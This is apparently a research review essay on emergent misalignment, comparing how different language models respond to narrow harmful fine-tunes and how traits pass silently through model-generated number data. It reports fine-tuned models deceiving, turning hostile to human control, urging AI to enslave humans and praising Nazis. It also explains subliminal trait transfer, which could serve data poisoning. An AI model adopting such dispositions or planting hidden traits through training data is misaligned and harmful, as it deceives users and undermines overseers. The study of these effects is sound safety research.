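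In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three openly available models on whole characters instead of single values. They used 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They built on Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles, and added synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They measured the preferences that models revealed through their choices and found clear changes across the whole character. Personas as different as "deeply caring" and "malevolent" make an effect of the training data easier to detect.

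### Why contrasting data have larger effects

An earlier study of image recognition, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023), showed that a small change in fine-tuning data can offset a bias from pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky trained models to spot bags under people's eyes. Raising the share of women among the positive examples from 20% to 30% cut a gender bias in the models' errors by about two fifths.

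The cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases found a much smaller effect of data, but its two instruction datasets were not designed to differ on those biases. Ordinary instruction datasets also leave less room for a data effect because they all teach a model to answer requests helpfully, and many contain text from the same few chatbots.

The examples within an ordinary dataset can also work against each other. Suppose that people compare two particular answers many times and prefer the first in a fraction *p* of the comparisons. DPO's loss is then lowest when

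change in the log-odds of the first answer over the second = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / β

If the labels are split evenly, the best change is zero, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. At 95% agreement, the change is about fifteen times as large as at 55%. Reversing every label reverses the direction of the change. The formula shows why agreement among the labels can matter more than the number of examples, although real training usually stops well before reaching the best change, and real answers differ in many ways at once.

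Researchers studying OLMo 3 saw the effect of conflicting examples when they fine-tuned one copy of the model on all of WildChat and another on only the safer half. The second copy became safer than the first, despite training on fewer examples. Similarly, training on the less safe half of a preference dataset made a copy less safe than training on the whole dataset did.

A dataset's effect also depends on how it differs from the model's existing behaviour. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the model became less safe, although the better answer in each pair was usually the safer one. They attribute this to even the better answers being less safe than what the model would have written itself. The same dataset might have made a less cautious model safer.

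They also trained two copies on the same OLMo preference pairs, with the labels reversed for one of them. The original labels made the model less cautious, and the reversed labels made it more cautious. The reversed labels produced the larger change, possibly because they reinforced what supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model.

Removing a trait may be harder than adding one. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it.

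## How differently do models respond to the same narrow fine-tune?

The same narrow fine-tune can make one model behave badly on all sorts of subjects and leave another almost unchanged. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment, misaligned behaviour rose by an average of 56.5% of the largest possible increase in Ministral-3-14B and 0.1% in Qwen3.8-27B. Among the other six models, the largest average rise was almost four times the smallest. It's less certain how much of this variation comes from the models themselves, because two of them seem to have barely learned what the datasets were meant to teach.

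### The first experiments

The effect became known in early 2025 through GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with insecure code and no warning or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. On eight such questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

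As controls, Betley and colleagues trained one set of models on secure code, another on examples of complying with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None of these models became misaligned in the same way, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. They suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant looks malicious if it secretly adds security holes to a user's program, but not if it supplies them for a lesson.

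The same kind of training produced misaligned answers about 50% of the time in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and at a rate close to zero in weaker models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues extended the work to smaller open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the rate rose with model size except in Gemma.

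These early results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and the test was rough. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the eight.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how the questions are posed. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test's prompts substantially changes the rate in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The test can also produce false positives. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We Need a Better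 Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment*, found that a small Qwen model counted as misaligned even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets.

### Measuring eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark, EMERGE, to avoid these problems. It has 3,202 questions, about 400 for each of eight behaviours:

- deception
- sycophancy
- hallucination
- discrimination
- abusive content
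- dangerous content
- hostility to human control
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Each model answered every question ten times. Two judge models, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, scored the answers, and both ranked the eight models in the same order.

A model trained on insecure code that agrees to write malware may only be repeating its training. Domingues and colleagues therefore left out any question on a subject that appeared in the fine-tuning data. For the remaining questions, they compared the rate of each behaviour before and after fine-tuning:

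shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This is the rise as a share of the room left before the behaviour reaches 100%, as in the earlier comparison of scales, and it is negative if the behaviour has become rarer. For example, before any fine-tuning, Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive on 70% of the deception questions, which press a model to deny something it knows to be true. That left room for a rise of 30 percentage points, and the average rise of 12 points was about two fifths of that.

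For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on a matched control with the same requests but good answers instead of bad ones. The average shift was 0.233 after the harmful datasets and −0.023 after the controls. So the misalignment comes from the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself or the subject of the requests.

These are the average shifts over the thirteen datasets, with three of the eight behaviours shown separately. The last column gives the change in percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

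| | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ministral-3-14B** | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 | +1.0 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 | +1.3 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 | +0.6 |
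| **Gemma-4-31B** | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

A model that shifts a lot on one behaviour usually shifts a lot on the others. Domingues and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset and found that a single pattern accounted for 77.5% of the variation across the eight behaviours. This supports the idea that some models are generally more susceptible to this kind of training than others.

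The main exception is deception, on which Gemma-3-12B shifted further than Llama-3.3-70B, though it shifted less on all seven other behaviours. How the shift is measured also matters most for deception, because it was so common to begin with. Deception rose by 35 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B (from 40%) and 27 points in Ministral (from 58%), but Ministral's rise was larger as a share of the largest possible increase. Deception is also one of the behaviours on which the judges agreed least with a human's labels.

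### Are larger models more susceptible?

EMERGE shows no clear relation between model size and susceptibility. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same average shift although one is three times the size of the other, and Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between size and average shift is about −0.1. Release dates don't explain the order either. The two newest models shifted least, but the third newest, Ministral, doesn't fit that pattern.

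Schreiber and Goldstein came to the opposite conclusion about size. They trained GPT-4o and twelve open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

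Each open model was trained with two random seeds and counted as consistently misaligned only if its insecure copy scored significantly worse than its secure copy both times. Of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B met this standard. Three more showed a significant difference with one seed. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67.

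The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute their correlation to the models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion. Training on insecure code had little effect on most of the smaller models in both studies. When Domingues and colleagues asked their models the original eight questions after this training, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, compared with the 20% first reported for GPT-4o. Their own test detected some change, mainly in discrimination. Eight models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation with size in either direction.

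Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested significantly more misaligned, and the effect was larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. They suggest that this is because reckless advice to patients is closer than insecure code to their test sentences about harm and safety. Most of these models would therefore have looked resistant to a researcher who used only the code, and susceptible to one who used only the medical advice.

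The amount of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints of each model during training and looked for the last one that was no worse than its secure counterpart. This was step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and step 28 for the one affected run of Llama-3.1-70B. If they had stopped every run at step 20, only DeepSeek-V3.1 would have shown the effect with both seeds. Some apparent differences in susceptibility may therefore be differences in how soon the effect begins.

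### Did every model learn the narrow task?

Ministral's lead over the other models is probably somewhat exaggerated. Fine-tuning lowered its ability scores by 6.7 points, and the share of its answers that made sense fell by 23 points. A model that has lost knowledge will make more false statements, which can count as hallucination or deception. Ministral also shifted by 0.275 after the secure-code control, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. The requests in that control differed from those in the insecure-code dataset, but the result still suggests that fine-tuning of any kind disrupts Ministral more than it disrupts the others.

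But lost ability can't fully explain Ministral's shift. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and ended up in the middle of the table. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, changes in ability were only weakly related to the behaviours that depend on getting facts right.

The result at the other end of the table is harder to interpret. Qwen3.8's overall rate of misaligned behaviour went from 13.5% to 13.7%, which looks like remarkable resistance. But two of the thirteen datasets directly train behaviours that EMERGE measures, hallucination and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues left these results out of the averages, since a model that hallucinates after hallucination training has only learned its task. They report them separately as a check that the training worked:

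| | Shift in sycophancy after sycophancy training | Shift in hallucination after hallucination training |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 0.832 | 0.479 |
| **Ministral-3-14B** | 0.675 | 0.995 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.535 | 0.930 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.455 | 0.831 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 0.263 | 0.672 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 0.224 | 0.974 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | −0.001 | 0.000 |

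By this check, Qwen3.8 learned neither behaviour and Gemma-4-31B learned almost nothing. A model can't be expected to generalise a behaviour it hasn't learned, so their low positions in the main table may mean only that the training was too weak for them.

Domingues and colleagues confirmed that the added LoRA matrices were active in Qwen3.8 and that training had converged. They suggest that the model's architecture limited the effect. In most language models, every layer has an attention component, which draws information from earlier words, and another component that processes the result. In Qwen3.8, only 16 of the 64 layers have full attention, and the other 48 use a different mechanism to carry information forward. LoRA changed the processing components in all 64 layers and the attention in those 16, but not the mechanism in the other 48.

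This may be part of the explanation, but I doubt it is all of it, because the earlier work on small open models produced emergent misalignment with the smallest possible LoRA, a single pair of rank-one matrices.

 Nor does it cover Gemma-4-31B, for which Domingues and colleagues offer no such account.

The learning rate may also explain some of the differences between models. Domingues and colleagues used the same rate for all eight, but the same rate can amount to strong training for one model and weak training for another. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap between its insecure and secure copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, though the model still learned to write insecure code almost as well. A fairer comparison would adjust the training so that every model learned the narrow task equally well before testing the other behaviours.

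### Does the order of the models depend on the dataset?

In the check on the two trained behaviours, Llama-3.3-70B shifted more than Gemma-3-12B after hallucination training (0.974 versus 0.479) but less after sycophancy training (0.224 versus 0.832). Of the six models that clearly learned something, Gemma-3-12B shifted the least after hallucination training and the most after sycophancy training.

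These figures come from only 23 of 400 questions for hallucination and 71 of 400 for sycophancy, because both datasets cover so many subjects that the rule against overlapping subjects removed the rest. Even so, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the reversal. If Gemma started from its usual rates of the two behaviours, the standard errors of its shifts would be roughly 0.15 and 0.10 at most, while the gaps between the two models are 0.50 and 0.61.

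The narrow range of the remaining questions is a bigger concern. According to the published breakdown of subjects, 21 of the 23 hallucination questions ask about common misconceptions. In 57 of the 71 sycophancy questions, the user challenges a correct answer, usually in mathematics, by asking whether the model is sure. The second result therefore mainly shows that Gemma became much more likely than Llama to abandon a correct answer under mild pressure. It may not hold for other kinds of sycophancy.

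The reversal also concerns the behaviours the datasets were built to train, which differed in each case. It shows that how easily a model learns a bad habit depends on the habit, but not that the order of the models changes for emergent misalignment, which is by definition a change in behaviour the training didn't cover.

Better evidence comes from ranking the eight models by their average shift after fine-tuning on each dataset. Domingues and colleagues compared these rankings and found an average correlation of 0.80 between pairs of datasets. The lowest was 0.33, between the datasets of wrong mathematics and bad medical advice. They conclude that the order is broadly consistent.

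The average correlation of 0.80 comes largely from three models that lie far from the rest. If Ministral came first and the two newest models came last on every dataset, the correlation would average 0.76 even with the other five in random order. The rankings are therefore good evidence that some models respond more than others to nearly any of these datasets, but weak evidence that the five in the middle have a stable order.

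The choice of dataset makes a large difference to most of the models and almost none to Qwen3.8. If the effects of starting model and dataset simply added, the choice of dataset would make the same difference to every model, so the two must interact to some extent. Domingues and colleagues don't estimate how much of the variation is due to each of the starting model, the dataset and their interaction.

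### Seeds and earlier post-training

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance in training could also partly explain the reversal. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results of a narrow fine-tune can vary. In the five open models that showed a significant effect at least once, the two seeds' results differed by 0.2 to 1.4 points on the ten-point scale. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second was significant.

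The averages in EMERGE are more reliable than the individual results because each combines thirteen runs. If chance affects those runs independently, averaging reduces its effect to a little over a quarter of what it is in a single run. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Ministral and Llama-3.3-70B, but it could easily change the order of Qwen3-8B, the two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-32B, whose averages are all within 0.04 of one another.

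More seeds wouldn't show whether the differences between models arose in pretraining or later, because all eight starting models had already been post-trained. But tests on base models show that emergent misalignment doesn't require earlier post-training. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. The model then answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the code of a small web application. In this format it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did, although they warn that insecure code and misaligned answers become hard to distinguish there. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite in DeepSeek-V3.1, with an average effect of 1.8 points in the base version and 3.7 in the post-trained one.

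## What in the starting model decides how it responds?

The starting models in these experiments differ in many ways, so several things could explain why they respond differently. A model may already have had the harmful disposition before the narrow fine-tune, or fine-tuning may have undone its earlier safety training. The new data may have suited one model better than another, or the same training settings may have had a stronger effect on it. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported competing accounts of emergent misalignment with different models, datasets and training methods, which makes it impossible to test the accounts against each other. Much of the evidence is also about which questions bring out misalignment in a given model, and bears only indirectly on why one model is more susceptible than another.

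### Was the disposition already there?

Pretraining text contains plenty of malice and bad advice, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset might bring out what the model learned from it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for signs of this in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions on risky financial advice or insecure code, then asked hundreds of questions, each at least 50 times. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). Some questions led to far more harmful answers than others.

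They then ran the same questions through the models from before the narrow fine-tune and recorded the activations, the numbers inside the network. They fitted a regression to predict each question's score after fine-tuning from these activations, and tested it on questions left out of the fit. The table shows how much of the variation in scores between questions the regression predicted. Each range covers two ways of summarising the activations.

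| Fine-tuning data and test questions | Activations from the base model | Activations from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial advice, 1,414 general questions** | 41–44% | 39–44% |
| **Financial advice, 320 questions about harm** | 46–48% | 49–52% |
| **Insecure code, 320 questions about harm** | 27–32% | 22–38% |

The two checkpoints predict about equally well, with averages of 39% for the base model and 41% for the instruction-tuned one. The prediction is moderately strong, with a typical error of 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average score.

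So whatever the regression picks up was already present after pretraining. But it may reflect the questions more than the model. Any model that understands a question about revenge probably represents it differently from a question about fractions, and the revenge question leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing a fine-tuned model with a base model from another family. If Llama's activations predicted Qwen's scores as well as Qwen's own activations did, the result would reveal little about Qwen's own dispositions. The base model's answers predicted the scores after fine-tuning less well than its activations did, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between the answers' scores and the later ones.

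Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also predicted misalignment from the starting model's activations, using a simpler measure. They averaged the activations over all the prompts in a harmful dataset and calculated how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures come from the layer that gave the best result in each model. They also compare averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker.

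Li and colleagues use this result to argue against a popular explanation, that narrow fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona it learned in pretraining. When they told four models to act evil, without fine-tuning them, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.08. In the same four models fine-tuned on insecure code, it averaged −0.75. They reason that distance shouldn't matter if fine-tuning worked like the instruction. But the correlations behind the −0.08 average varied widely, from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. A persona could also appear more readily in situations that resemble the training data, so the result is evidence against a complete switch of character but not against every explanation that involves a persona.

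They also found that different datasets can change a model in different ways. Earlier work had found that several harmful datasets push a model's activations in a shared direction. In OLMo, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. A model that resists one dataset may therefore have no general protection against others.

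Neither study varied what the models had learned in pretraining. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using an artificial language. Each task in the language has two valid kinds of answer, such as the last or the first item in a sequence, and they labelled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained four small models on data in which the share of examples with misaligned answers ranged from 32.5% to 100%. They then trained all four to give aligned answers, and finally fine-tuned them briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

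For the easiest task, 15% to 18% of answers outside that task were misaligned, and the pretraining mix made little difference. For the hardest, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned pretraining examples grew. So exposure to misaligned examples in pretraining can affect how far the effects of later fine-tuning spread, even after alignment training. But the labels carry no meaning in this language, so the experiment can't show whether real malice in pretraining text would have the same effect.

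### Does fine-tuning strip away earlier safety training?

Emergent misalignment might instead be the loss of something that post-training added. As some evidence for this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment scores lost more during training on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after accounting for size. But a model that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall. Chance errors in the starting scores also produce some of this correlation, because a score that is too high at the start makes the later fall look larger. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the correlation may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

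Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. This also fits the idea that many kinds of further training weaken safety training. But in the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the matched datasets of good answers did not increase misalignment on average, so further training does not always have this effect.

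If fine-tuning only removed safety training, the model should return to something like its base version. Zhang and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before and after training on insecure code, show a different pattern:

| Subject of the question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wish** | 90 | 100 | 78 |
| **Boredom** | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| **Making quick money** | 87 | 97 | 80 |
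| **Gender roles** | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| **Being fed up with a husband** | 68 | 99 | 94 |

The fine-tuned model was more harmful than the base model on the first three questions, but it kept most of the improvement from post-training on the last two. The researchers had to ask the base model the questions in a different format, which may explain some of the gaps but seems unlikely to explain both patterns. Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have taught the model something new as well as weakening what it had learned in post-training.

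Misalignment is also easy to reverse. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned and trained them on good answers from a single subject and type of request. Almost any choice of subject and type brought misalignment close to zero, even on very different requests. Earlier safety training may survive and take effect again after a little further training, or good answers may generalise widely by themselves. Training a misaligned model that never had safety training on the same good answers would help to separate these possibilities.

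### How well do the data suit the model?

The same experiments test what spreads from harmful data and whether this differs between models. Askin and colleagues crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For each combination, they made a harmful dataset and an aligned one with the same requests, giving 24 datasets. In one example, a user feels well after nine months on an antidepressant and asks about stopping. The harmful answer tells the user to go ahead, while the aligned one explains the risks and recommends seeing the prescribing doctor.

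Askin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, all instruction-tuned, on 4,100 examples from each harmful dataset, then tested every copy on all twelve combinations of domain and task. In all three models, misalignment spread more easily to another domain than to another task. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tutored badly in finance, but it was less likely to write a misleading summary, even of a medical text. Advice and tutoring were the main exception, as training on either strongly affected the other. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because both can involve telling the user what to do.

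For two of the models, they also give average rates of misaligned answers for each training task. The averages cover all three training domains and all twelve test sets, including the one that matches the training data:

| Task in the harmful data | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tutoring** | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| **Advice** | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| **Critique** | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| **Summarising** | 22.7% | 24.2% |
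| **Average** | 52.1% | 46.5% |

The tasks rank in the same order for both models. In the analysis of variance on these eight averages, the data accounts for 95% of the variance, the base model for 3%, and interaction and seed variation together for 2%. The data's share would be smaller without the summarising task, which produced little misalignment in either model. Still, the kind of request in the data mattered much more than the choice between these two models.

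The form of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice, while keeping the content the same. The advice format led to more misaligned answers, probably because it is closer to the test questions. With the programming format, the rate dropped by an average of 52.5%. This may help explain why insecure code has so little effect on many models.

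Besides the match between training data and test questions, the match between the data and what each model would have said without training could explain differences between models. A direct test would measure the probability each starting model assigns to the harmful answers. More probable answers should be easier to learn, but they also leave less to learn, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

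Some evidence on this comes from tests of ability. *OpenDataArena* (2025) compared more than 120 instruction datasets by using them to fine-tune three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. If a dataset's value were the same for every model, all three should rank the datasets alike. These are the rank correlations between the two Qwen models:

| Subject | Correlation of dataset rankings |
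|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | 0.90 |
| **Science** | 0.35 |
| **Code** | 0.28 |
| **General abilities** | −0.32 |
| **Overall** | 0.44 |

The best mathematics datasets for one model were usually the best for the other, but the rankings for general abilities were partly reversed. *OpenDataArena* suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach. The comparison also included only top-performing datasets, which may have lowered the correlations, because leaving out datasets that do badly on both models can turn a weak positive correlation negative.

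The team doesn't give correlations for Llama, but describes some science datasets that helped Qwen and often failed to help Llama, and others that did the opposite. LIMO, a very small mathematics dataset, even lowered Llama's mathematics score. With enough suitable data, though, the starting model can matter much less. A large dataset of worked solutions raised Llama's average in mathematics by 58.5 points to 74.5 and Qwen2.5's by 37.7 points to 77.4, shrinking the gap between them from 23.7 points to 2.9.

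### How strongly does the training act?

The results for Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-31B suggested that the same training can teach some models much less than others. To see how much the amount learned matters, Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. Runs that fitted the training data better were more misaligned, with a correlation of up to 0.84 between training loss and alignment score. They found no schedule that let the model learn the data equally well while staying much better aligned. The largest such improvement in alignment on their 320 questions about harm was about two points out of 100.

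This makes it risky to compare models after a fixed amount of training. Askin and colleagues found fairly similar rates of misalignment in different model families, whereas Domingues and colleagues found effects ranging from almost none to more than half the possible rise. Both teams used LoRA matrices of the same size and trained for one pass over the data, but Askin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher. The models, datasets and tests also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the different results. Still, weak training could exaggerate the differences between models if it ends when some have learned the task and others have not.

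Architecture could have a similar effect, as Domingues and colleagues suggest for Qwen3.8. The mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word, could also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work that found small mixture-of-experts models less vulnerable to losing their safety training. But in their own experiments, the only two open models that became misaligned with both seeds were large mixture-of-experts models, so the design doesn't protect models in general.

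### A difference traced to pretraining

The clearest link between pretraining and a model's response to later training comes from work on mathematics problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning but rewarded their answers at random. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 problem set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

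Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something Qwen could already do. Shao and colleagues suggest this was its habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Their training algorithm used clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, even when the rewards are random.

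*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the difference between Qwen and Llama but attributes it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its training datasets don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. That is weak evidence, since Qwen could have memorised the test problems from elsewhere on the web. The paper argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers.

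*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, comparing two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model instead of different model families. One came from the end of main pretraining and the other from early in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more selective text. The later checkpoint had seen only 5 billion more tokens, after almost 3.9 trillion. Both then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and their LoRA matrices started from the same values. The outcomes still differed, so the extra pretraining must have been the cause. The experiment doesn't show which part of the text was responsible, or that the same cause explains Qwen's gain.

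Post-training can also change how a model responds to further training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards clearly helped the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but barely helped the instruction-tuned version. Part of the base model's gain may have come from learning the answer format, because a format mismatch probably lowered its starting score.

### The missing test

Research on emergent misalignment needs a similar comparison, with the same narrow fine-tune applied to the base and post-trained versions of several model families. If the families differed just as much when fine-tuned from their base models, the cause would lie in pretraining or architecture. If they differed only when fine-tuned from their post-trained versions, earlier post-training would be the more likely cause.

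Schreiber and Goldstein did part of this with insecure code, using a sentence-completion test that also works on base models. The table gives the gap in alignment between the copies trained on secure and insecure code, in points out of ten, for each of two seeds. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 1.34, 2.29* | 3.06*, 4.42* |
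| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.34, 1.00* | No significant gap |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Unlike in DeepSeek, post-training may have made Qwen slightly less susceptible, but this could easily be chance, given the two seeds and variable results. In DeepSeek's base version, the one affected run showed no significant gap until after step 36 of 40, so a slightly shorter experiment would have made that version look immune.

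A full test would therefore need more seeds and training adjusted so that every model learns the narrow task equally well. It would also need several harmful datasets besides insecure code, each with a matched control.

A base model and its post-trained version differ in two ways, because post-training teaches a model both to act as an assistant and to avoid harm. Zhang and colleagues propose testing a third version, a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions without any safety training. If this version became as misaligned as the fully post-trained one, the loss of safety training could not be the main explanation. Giving every family's base model the same instruction data, with and without safety examples, would make the test a full crossed design.

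## Can fine-tuning data carry a trait only to models with a shared origin?

A crossed design assumes that a dataset is the same treatment for every starting model. That may be false when a language model wrote the data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect is strongest between models that share a starting point, so data written by a model may affect models that share its starting point differently from those that don't.

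### How numbers can carry a preference

In the best-known version, the researcher gives a "teacher" model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls". The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any answer containing anything except numbers and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student never receives the system prompt, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

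In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a preference for cats. The student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference, chose them in 2.9%.

The effect depends heavily on the setup. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, it did so in only 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

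They also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, so they call the effect an artifact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar contrast with about 26,000 number sequences. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA matrices named it 87% of the time. But full fine-tuning transferred the preference when they used far more data. The many crossed experiments that use LoRA on modest datasets are therefore the most exposed to this effect, though full fine-tuning doesn't rule it out.

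### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a short mathematical argument, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights θ, and that training then moves the teacher by a small amount *d*. Let *f*(θ) be the network's outputs on the inputs that the student will train on. The Jacobian *J* is the table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs have changed by

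*f*(θ + *d*) − *f*(θ) = *Jd*

The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start this difference is *Jd*, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student's weights by

η*J*ᵀ*Jd*

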